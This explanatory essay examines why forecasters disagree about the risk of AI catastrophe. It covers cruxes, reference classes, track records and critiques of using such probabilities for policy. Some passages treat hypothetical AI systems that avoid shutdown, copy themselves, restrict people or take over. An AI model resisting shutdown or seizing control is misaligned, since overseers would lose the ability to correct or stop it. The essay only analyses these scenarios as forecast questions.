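The two groups give different risks even when they assume the same event, so different expectations about 2030 don't explain the disagreement. Even after AI had twice killed large numbers of people, the median sceptic would put the risk at only 1.3%. Some of these figures are not very reliable, though. In a quicker version of the question about mass deaths, the concerned group's median risk was 37% instead of 17%.

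The two sides may also have pictured different events. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous might take "avoids shutdown" to mean that a system defies a powerful government. A sceptic might imagine a case that technically meets the definition but harms nobody.

Rosenberg and colleagues measured how informative a question is by how much of a forecaster's uncertainty it would remove. Uncertainty about an event with probability p is

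H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

which is zero at 0% and 100% and highest at 50%. The value of a question is the forecaster's uncertainty now, minus the average uncertainty they expect to have once they know the answer. Suppose someone puts the risk at 20%. They think there is a 35% chance that AI will learn to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, which would raise the risk to 28%. Otherwise it would fall to 15.7%. Knowing the answer would remove only about 2% of their uncertainty, yet this would have been one of the concerned group's better questions.

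For each group, the most informative question about 2030 was whether people they already trusted would change their minds. For the sceptics these were other superforecasters, and for the concerned group they were alignment researchers. The median sceptic would not change their forecast at all if the alignment researchers became less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants gave weight to their peers' views more because they expected those peers to change their minds only in response to surprising new information than because they wanted to conform. Either way, people who trust different experts can continue to disagree widely even when they hear the same news.

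Some popular topics were useless as cruxes. The median person in each group would learn nothing about the risk from finding out whether the US economy grew by an average of 4% a year, or whether the government required companies to test AI systems before releasing them.

### The crux that closes one point of the gap

The question most likely to bring the groups together was whether METR would find dangerous AI abilities. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated its effect on each of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. In the median pair, the sceptic put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and the concerned participant put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. That gap would grow to about 30.3 points if METR found the abilities and shrink to about 19.2 if it didn't.

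The sceptic gave this finding a 15% chance and the concerned participant 31.5%. The geometric mean of their odds gives 22.2%, so the expected gap is

22.2% × 30.3 + 77.8% × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

This is 1 point less than before. (Rosenberg and colleagues, whose measure works with logarithms, put the reduction at 1.2 points.)

Even this small reduction depends on using a compromise probability for the finding. With the concerned participant's own 31.5%, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, because someone with consistent forecasts can't expect new evidence to raise or lower them on average. With the sceptic's 15%, the expected gap shrinks to 20.9 points. The question therefore brings the pair together only if the dangerous abilities are less likely than the concerned participant thinks.

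The sceptics' low starting forecasts limit how much they can expect any question to change those forecasts. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can give themselves at most a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% forecast already averages out to 0.1%. So a small expected effect does not mean that the participants searched badly for questions.

In a related study, *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for better questions by interviewing 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each person first estimated the chance that AI would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive at some point before 2100. They then named events that were at least 10% likely and would greatly change this estimate. Some events were only likely if an earlier one had happened, so the answers formed a branching tree.

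The researchers turned the interview answers into 75 questions and asked eight forecasters, seven of whom held Good Judgment's title, to rate them. They compared 13 of these questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites, and nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the ten. Among questions about events by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones, and a difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.025).

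The best question was about AI causing large-scale deaths, followed by an ineffective response. It would remove about 6.3% of a forecaster's uncertainty on average, compared with 0.28% for the best popular question. Another good question was whether AI systems would restrict people on a large scale by 2030, for example by freezing the assets of 1% of a country's population for more than a year.

These ratings show how much forecasters expect to change their minds, which they can misjudge. McCaslin and colleagues also found weak evidence that superforecasters cared most about visible harm, while specialists cared more about advanced abilities and alignment. But all the specialists were very worried and all the superforecasters fairly sceptical, so we can't tell from the study whether the difference came from their level of worry, their training or their forecasting skill. The 2023 project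 has much the same problem.

### Does a long chain of premises lower the answer?

Good Judgment's superforecasters reached their 1% by working through Carlsmith's six premises, and some critics think this format itself produces low numbers. Multiplying six premises at 80% each gives 26%, and at 90% each gives 53%. To reach the 77% that Soares considered a minimum, a forecaster would have to average about 96% per premise, and many people hesitate to be that confident about anything to do with future AI.

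People may also forget, when estimating the probability of each step in an argument, to assume that the earlier steps are true. Suppose there is a 50% chance that alignment is hard, an 80% chance of serious failures if it is, and no chance if it isn't. The overall chance of serious failures is then 40%. A forecaster who gives 40% for the second step, instead of 80%, will multiply 50% by 40% and get 20%. The same mistake at each later step would lower the total further.

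The same reasoning can also support a high estimate of risk. If safety requires six things to go right, and each has an independent 80% chance, the chance that all six do is only 26%, so the risk is 74%. One concerned participant in the 2023 project wrote that "non-extinction looks conjunctive", meaning that several things must all happen for people to survive.

Lifland made a related complaint when he reviewed Carlsmith's report. He thought its premises encourage readers to picture one system or group of systems trying to take over, when safety requires every developer to avoid deploying such a system. He wanted forecasters to ask how humanity could reach a state in which dangerous systems were very unlikely to appear, not only how a catastrophe might happen. He compared this to a strategy board game, where good players think about which positions would make them confident of winning.

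Suppose ten developers each have a 5% chance of deploying a dangerous system, and their chances are independent. The chance that at least one does so is then 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. A forecaster who imagines a typical developer could easily guess too low. However, real developers' chances are not independent, because they learn from each other's accidents and face the same laws. One dangerous system also may not be enough to disempower humanity.

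Carlsmith replied that the question of how the future could go well was too broad for his report, because it would also cover misuse of obedient AI, merely mediocre futures and dangers unrelated to AI. He agreed that reaching a state where nobody deploys systems that disempower humanity was important, and that the report could have emphasised this more. Lifland accepted that his own approach would be harder, but still thought forecasters needed to know which situations would be stable enough to prevent a catastrophe.

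The superforecasters' answers about AGI are the better test of how much the six-step format lowered their risk estimate, because those answers involve only two steps. They imply a risk of about 2.4%, allowing until 2200 for the catastrophe. The superforecasters also gave a direct estimate of 1%, but it can't show the format's effect because most of them had probably multiplied their six probabilities to get it.

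Lifland's answer is further evidence that the format can't explain most of the gap. Despite his objections, he used the same six premises and got 30% for 2070. The format may have lowered the superforecasters' estimate by a factor of a few, but it still allows high ones.

Some of the disagreement is about how far to trust long arguments. In the 2023 project, the sceptics gave them less weight than the concerned group did. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that this was because predicting a break with the past takes a longer argument than pointing out that nothing like it has happened before. Another agreed that this probably explains why the case for concern is long, but said that long arguments about the future are still usually wrong, and thought it a bad sign that this one had failed to persuade people with good forecasting records.

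### Where forecasters start

For most questions, a good forecaster starts with how often something has happened in a group of similar cases, called a reference class, and then adjusts for what is different this time. AI catastrophe has no obvious reference class. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, an analysis from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates the problem with a die. One side definitely has a star and three others might. A person asked for the chance of rolling a star could reasonably say 1/6 or 4/6, depending on how the question is put, because most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing what is on the die.

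Zach Freitas-Groff collected many possible reference classes for AI catastrophe. They give a starting probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6 that AGI causes human extinction by 2070, depending on which classes one uses and how one combines them. The table shows his weighted averages for some of the classes, as chances over 50 years.

| Reference class | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
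| Species that die out after a more capable species appears | 6.7% | 0.5% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed to threaten humanity | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Products with serious defects | 2.3% | 0.06% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0.005% | 0.0004% |

Even within one class, the result depends on how one counts. Humanity has survived every invention so far. After n threatening inventions and no extinctions, the rule Freitas-Groff used gives the next one a probability of

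0.5 / (n + 1)

The same history gives a starting probability of about 6% if one counts seven broad types of invention, but 0.6% if one counts 81 separate inventions.

Freitas-Groff also looked at how much of humanity's resources AGI might control, and the reference classes gave estimates between 5% and 60%. A forecaster who follows them will therefore start with a much higher number for a loss of control than for extinction. He called the exercise rough and did not want people to treat the results as final.

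Forecasters who agree completely about the evidence can still disagree widely if they start from different probabilities. If one starts at 1 in 6 and another at 1 in 10,000, evidence that makes the odds of catastrophe ten times as high moves the first to 67% and the second to 0.1%. They would need much more evidence before their estimates came close together.

People's starting points may not come from a deliberate choice of reference class. In the public survey connected with the XPT, the median estimate of extinction risk was far lower when people saw examples of very rare events before answering. This is anchoring, where a number someone has just seen shifts their estimate towards it.

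Participants in the 2023 project seemed to start from different assumptions. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group thought more about what happened to other species when humans arrived, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents. These descriptions come from what participants said in discussion, so they may partly be justifications for numbers the participants already had in mind.

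Both groups expected very capable AI this century, but they disagreed widely about what would follow. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics thought AI would need much better physical abilities first, or that a long list of tasks would still require people.

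The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were surprisingly close. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life very poor. This question covered more outcomes as well as a longer period, so it's unclear how much of the agreement came from the extra time. But the sceptics thought the risk was spread fairly evenly over the thousand years, while the concerned group expected most of it before 2100. A forecast that stops in 2070 or 2100 therefore leaves out most of the danger the sceptics expected.

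## How much weight can these estimates bear?

Nobody will be able to score forecasts about 2070 or 2100 for decades. Until then, trust in these estimates has to rest on the forecasters' track records on shorter-term questions or on the arguments behind their numbers. Their track records are good, but on a very different kind of question. In the XPT, the one large exercise that covered both near-term AI progress and long-term risk, the more accurate forecasters were no more or less worried about catastrophe than the others.

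### Samotsvety's record

Samotsvety's best-known results come from INFER, the platform where its founders began forecasting as a team. INFER compares each forecaster's Brier score with the crowd's, and a negative relative score means the forecaster's errors were smaller than the crowd's.

| Season | Samotsvety | Second-best team |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | −0.912 | −0.062 |
| 2021 | −3.259 | −0.889 |

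INFER's own professional forecasters scored −0.267 in 2021. Even on the doubled scale, a Brier score can't exceed 2, so −3.259 must be a total over many questions, not an average. A team can build up a larger lead by answering more questions, so the totals don't show how much more accurate Samotsvety was on a typical question.

An older copy of Samotsvety's record lists the 2021 scores as −2.43 and −1.039. Their ratio, about 2.3, fits Scott Alexander's remark that the team was "around twice as good as the next-best team" better than the newer figures' ratio of 3.7. Samotsvety came first in both versions.

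In 2020, Samotsvety's three founders came fifth, sixth and seventh out of 152 individual forecasters on INFER (now the RAND Forecasting Initiative). In 2021, its members took four of the top five places out of 397. Luck could explain one good year, but it is a poor explanation for doing so well two years in a row.

Eight of the eleven people who made the AI forecasts have published scores on Good Judgment Open. According to Samotsvety, their Brier scores were 21% to 37% lower than the median. The group invited many of its members because of scores like these, so some of their advantage may be luck.

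All of this evidence comes from forecasts of near-term events. INFER's 2020 season lasted thirteen months and its 2021 season nine. Samotsvety also reached fourth place on another site, Insight Prediction, with a single large bet that Russia would invade Ukraine, which was also a near-term question. The record shows that its members weigh current evidence well, which should help with a forecast for 2100, but nobody knows how much.

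Short-term questions also let forecasters find their mistakes. In a post-mortem on Samotsvety's blog, one forecaster examined their prediction about *Moore v. Harper*, a US Supreme Court case about the theory that state courts can't review the rules state legislatures set for federal elections. The forecaster had given an 81% chance that the Court would reject the theory but overturn the ruling by North Carolina's supreme court. The Court rejected the theory and upheld the ruling.

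The forecaster looked for errors instead of blaming bad luck. Something with a 19% chance happens about one time in five, but accepting that as an excuse would mean that no forecast could ever be wrong. The forecaster found errors in three areas: how specific a base rate to use, how to adjust it for the details of the case, and cognitive bias. For example, the base rate could be how often the Court overturns any ruling it reviews, or how often it overturns rulings on elections. Forecasters of an AI takeover face the same choices with much less history to guide them, and they won't learn within a year whether they were right.

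### Who was right about AI progress?

The XPT offers a more relevant test, because the same people forecast both AI progress and the risk of extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. Three of them concerned how well AI systems would do on tests of mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading comprehension (QuALITY), and a fourth concerned when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

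| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the experts gave the actual outcomes two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. The four results are far from independent, because the same improvements in language models drove all of them. Treated as a single surprise, they favour the experts by about 3 to 1. If they were independent, the ratio would be about 65 to 1.

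Experts did worse than superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. Perhaps people who specialise in a technology tend to expect it to advance quickly, which would have made the experts' forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for hydrogen.

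Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Both did far better than educated members of the public, whose typical score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

Individual forecasters failed to beat two very simple rules, one assuming that nothing will change and the other that the current trend will continue. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. A forecaster who always predicts no change will also be right about AI catastrophe until one happens. Success on questions like these is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster has good judgment about a break with the past.

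The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but it still did not clearly beat the trend rule.

The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by how accurately they had predicted events, and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, although earlier results had shown that participants who were good at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates. The study had only 38 questions, many of them on related subjects, so it could have missed a modest link between accuracy and estimated risk in either direction.

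Correcting for superforecasters' underestimates of AI progress alone would make little difference to the Good Judgment panel's estimate of the danger. The panel already gave APS systems an 80% chance by 2070, and raising this to 100% would increase its 1% risk of catastrophe to about 1.25%. In its AGI forecasts, raising the 40% chance of AGI by 2070 to 100% would increase the overall risk from about 2.4% to 6%. To get close to Samotsvety's figures, the panel would also have to raise its estimate of the risk once such systems exist.

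People who worry about AI can forecast its near-term progress well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey of such people. The typical participant was a junior AI professional who expected human-level AI by 2040 and thought the consequences might be horrible. The participants' median forecasts were mostly accurate on five tests related to AI research. But they forecast only about a year ahead, and the result doesn't show that sceptics would have done worse.

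More XPT questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a prominent writer on AI risk, will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is almost no evidence.

### What have the quiet years taught us?

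It might seem that every year without a catastrophe should count heavily against the pessimists. Imagine two forecasters who, in 2022, gave a 25% and a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and who both thought the risk was the same every year. If P is a forecaster's probability for the whole 78 years, the chance they gave to four quiet years is

(1 − P)^(4/78)

The pessimist gave what has happened since 2022 a probability of 98.5%, and the sceptic gave it 99.95%. The ratio is about 1.014, so someone who trusted the two equally in 2022 should now put 50.4% on the sceptic being the better guide. Even if the pessimist is replaced by Samotsvety's most worried member, who said 91.5%, the ratio is only about 1.13.

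Waiting until 2100 would not settle which forecaster is right either. The sceptic gives a 99% chance of no catastrophe by then, and the pessimist gives 75%. A reader who started with 50% trust in the sceptic should raise it only to 57% if no catastrophe occurred, because the sceptic considered that outcome just 1.32 times as likely as the pessimist did. Someone who forecasts a 25% chance of catastrophe still thinks it most likely won't happen, so its absence cannot be strong evidence against them.

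The assumption of constant risk is unrealistic, but changing it often makes the years without a catastrophe less informative. Suppose someone expected AGI around 2041, as Samotsvety did in January 2023, and thought the danger would begin then. They would have been almost as sure as the sceptic that 2022 to 2026 would pass without a catastrophe. Those years count more against people who expected disaster early. If a forecaster had put the full 25% risk before the end of 2026, the absence of a catastrophe would now favour the sceptic by a ratio of about 1.3.

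Other events in those years are better evidence, including how fast AI improved and how AI systems behaved in tests.

### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think governments should not base policy on these estimates. They begin *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* with the principle that a government owes people reasons when it limits their freedom. If it stops companies from releasing AI models openly, for instance, it must justify this to everyone who would have benefited. They argue that a probability can serve as a justification only if the forecaster can show where it came from.

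One way to justify a probability is to count similar cases. An insurer can estimate your risk of a car accident from the accidents of similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the answer by 20%. Politics is harder, but in 2015, when Greece seemed likely to leave the euro, forecasters could at least look at other countries that had left international agreements or had to change currency. For AI catastrophe, people have tried comparisons with extinct species, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Freitas-Groff found starting probabilities ranging from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, which supports their point.

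A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate to larger ones. They can also use data from nuclear weapons tests to estimate how large an impact would raise enough dust to ruin farming worldwide. There is no comparable theory for AI. Some researchers estimate how much computation AGI will need by assuming it needs about as much as a human brain. This assumption is much shakier than any in the asteroid calculation, and it doesn't help estimate the chance of losing control of AI.

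Without similar cases or a theory, forecasters must rely on their own judgment. In the XPT, a quarter of the AI experts put extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave estimates at least a hundred times lower. Narayanan and Kapoor found that the participants' written reasons were mostly the kind of speculation anyone might offer. In one scenario, an AI system accidentally kills everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

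### Can a track record replace an explanation?

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a good track record is enough reason to trust an estimate of AI catastrophe that the forecaster can't fully explain, although people often trust forecasters on that basis. If someone with an excellent record on elections announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, you would not believe them, because forecasting elections is too different from forecasting an alien landing.

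They also argue that exaggerating tiny risks barely worsens a forecaster's score. In their thought experiment, two forecasters, F and G, know the true probability of every event. F always reports it. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so G reports a one-in-a-million risk as 1%. The two forecast different events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. How many forecasts would each have to make for F to have a 95% chance of the better score?

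The answer is about a trillion with the Brier score. If G's minimum is ε, it affects only a fraction ε of the events, and on those events the expected scores differ by about ε². The average difference over all events is therefore about ε³, or one in a million when ε is 1%. Random luck in the outcomes is far larger, and the number of forecasts needed to overcome it grows as

1 / ε⁶

The logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, requires about a hundred million forecasts.

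The numbers are this large only if F and G forecast different events. If they answer the same questions, luck affects both their scores in mostly the same way, and about 100,000 questions are enough. If every question is about an event with a true probability below 1%, about a thousand are enough. Around five of the thousand events would happen, while G's forecasts imply ten. A tournament with a thousand rare events would be a big but feasible project. It could identify people who habitually overestimate small risks, but it wouldn't show whether skill at forecasting other rare events carries over to AI.

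Narayanan and Kapoor think the published estimates are probably too high. People who worry about AI may be more likely to take up forecasting, and some may state high probabilities to show commitment to the cause. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to an event that then happens, so unsure forecasters have a reason to report the higher end of their range.

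This last argument is weaker than it looks. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 10%. Their best expected score comes from reporting the average, about 3.4%, even though the middle figure is 0.1%. But the average is also the right number for weighing a policy's expected costs and benefits, so the forecaster isn't exaggerating by reporting it.

The XPT rewarded participants for predicting other participants' long-range forecasts, and its medians are now public. If a future tournament used the same rewards, participants could do well by starting from those medians and changing them slightly. Their forecasts would then be closer together even if no one had learned more about AI.

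### What could a government do with them?

Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Scott Alexander that there is nothing wrong in principle with giving a probability to a unique event, and they accept that such estimates may help researchers and companies. But they think the available evidence is too poor to justify burdensome restrictions on other people.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer forecasts of milestones, such as AI's performance on tests or its effects on the economy, because people can check these forecasts and learn who is good at making them. The usefulness of such a forecast still depends on how the milestone is defined. More than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, but the question defined this by performance in graduate-level exams. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% but thought it meant little for policy.

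The resolved XPT questions complicate Narayanan and Kapoor's advice. Milestones turned out to be hard to forecast too, although scoring the forecasts revealed the mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that anyone who uses the XPT's risk estimates should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts', because earlier research had found specialists less accurate. The two groups were equally accurate on the resolved questions, which does not support that preference.

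One reader pointed out that Narayanan and Kapoor claim restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is difficult to know if nobody can estimate that risk. The reader agreed with their recommendation to adopt policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but wanted governments to check that the policies would also help if the risk is high.

The other reader asked what a forecast assumes about efforts to prevent the catastrophe. For an asteroid, one can estimate the danger if nobody tries to deflect it, then estimate how much a deflection mission would help. There is no obvious way to separate the two for AI, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of making them useful. A 5% forecast could mean that AI isn't very dangerous, or that it is extremely dangerous but people will work hard to make it safe. A minister who wrongly assumes the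 first might cancel the work that keeps the risk low. Conditional forecasts like the Swift Centre's could help if the question specifies the policy carefully.

People also interpret the same probability differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the risk at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for people whose estimates were about a thousand times lower.

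They argue convincingly against treating 1% or 25% as a measurement. But a government that refuses to use a number still has to decide how much to spend on preventing AI catastrophe, and its decision will make sense only if the risk is above or below some level. Writing down a probability at least lets others challenge it.

The teams' disagreement also matters only for measures that a 25% risk would justify but a 1% risk would not, since anything worth doing at the lower risk is worth doing at the higher one. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that with billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk can seem to justify halting AI development, so a guess at the low end can still have drastic consequences.

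### Whose estimate should count for more?

In September 2022, alongside Samotsvety's forecasts, Lifland ranked the sources he would defer to on AI risk.

1. Individuals with great judgment who have spent a very long time forecasting AI risk, such as Cotra and Carlsmith
2. Samotsvety's combined forecasts
3. A combined forecast from superforecasters
4. Individual AI specialists with great judgment who have spent less time on such forecasts

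He was least sure where to rank the specialists, and could imagine placing them as high as second. He admitted he was biased in ranking his own team above the superforecasters, but said personal experience made him fairly confident in the order.

Lifland gave little weight to anything else, including Metaculus. Anyone can join the site, and it rewards people for making quick forecasts on many questions. He guessed that fewer than 20% of those who forecast on AI there had done work equivalent to reading Carlsmith's report. He distrusted surveys of AI researchers because most don't see it as their job to think about what very powerful AI will do. He thought their views on the subject were often incoherent, and that many of them lacked good judgment.

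His ranking gives a lot of weight to time spent thinking about AI risk. More thought may well improve a forecast, but the people most willing to spend years on the subject are those who already find it alarming, so this criterion may favour high estimates. Good Judgment's reviewers showed that careful reading doesn't always lead to high estimates.

Carlsmith, whom Lifland put in the top group, wrote in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that he had moved somewhat, but not heavily, towards the superforecasters' lower numbers. The arguments he had read in their reviews had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how much to trust their numbers without persuasive arguments, especially on long-term questions, where their record is less proven. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was.

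He accepted that he had to move at least a little. If higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more worried, then lower ones had to make him less worried. In an invented example, suppose he puts the risk at 10% and thinks there is a 70% chance that the superforecasters will come out lower than him. If he would raise his estimate to 16% on learning that they had not, his estimate x after learning that they had must satisfy

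0.7 × x + 0.3 × 16% = 10%

so x is about 7.4%. The more he expected them to be sceptical, the less he should move when they are. Carlsmith had not written down a prediction beforehand, but thought he would have considered lower numbers more likely.

He also treated financial markets and the opinions of academic economists as evidence against his view, because both seemed to imply a lower chance of AI causing explosive economic growth than he gave. Together with the superforecasters' estimates and the XPT, this made him somewhat more sceptical of his own reasoning.

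Carlsmith noted that successful forecasters may be better than other people mainly at deciding how much weight each consideration deserves, a skill that is hard to put into words. A forecaster's written review could therefore contain only familiar arguments even if their estimate was better than his. If so, the fact that the reviews didn't persuade him is a weaker reason to keep his own estimate than it first appears.

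As long as both teams get some weight, the choice of which to trust more changes the final estimate less than the gap between them suggests. Their most comparable estimates, for catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070, are 38% from Samotsvety and 6% from the other team. Weighting them equally gives an average of 22%. Giving Samotsvety three times as much weight as the other team gives 30%, and the reverse gives 14%. A reader would have to give Samotsvety almost no weight to end up close to 6%. These averages are only rough, because the questions behind the two estimates still differ in deadline and scope.

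### Is forecasting worth the money?

In an online debate in 2026, a critic argued that forecasting did not deserve the funding it had received. After adding up figures from a funder's spreadsheets, the critic claimed that the Swift Centre had been given millions of dollars for research and teaching. The centre's executive director denied this and said most of its earnings came from projects for organisations that wanted help with decisions. The critic agreed to correct the claim.

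The EA Forum's page lists $2 million as received from the Future Fund by July 2022. This is hard to reconcile with the denial unless the fund collapsed before paying some of the money it had promised.

The director agreed with much of the criticism, saying that forecasting had probably received too much money and that most of it had gone to the wrong things, platforms and research. A few hundred thousand dollars would be enough, in the director's view, to keep public platforms such as Metaculus running. The director thought funders had neglected the most useful work, helping institutions make decisions, and that critics were now judging forecasting without it. The director mentioned projects for leading AI companies and for a British minister's team, but gave no evidence of how much these had improved any decision.

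Some participants doubted that helping AI companies was good, because it might speed up dangerous development. Others replied that companies need to know how dangerous their models are, and credited a British government evaluation of Claude Mythos's hacking abilities with helping to persuade Anthropic not to release the model publicly. One participant answered that an early release might have caused a small disaster and frightened governments into acting before AI became more dangerous, but was only about 51% sure of this.
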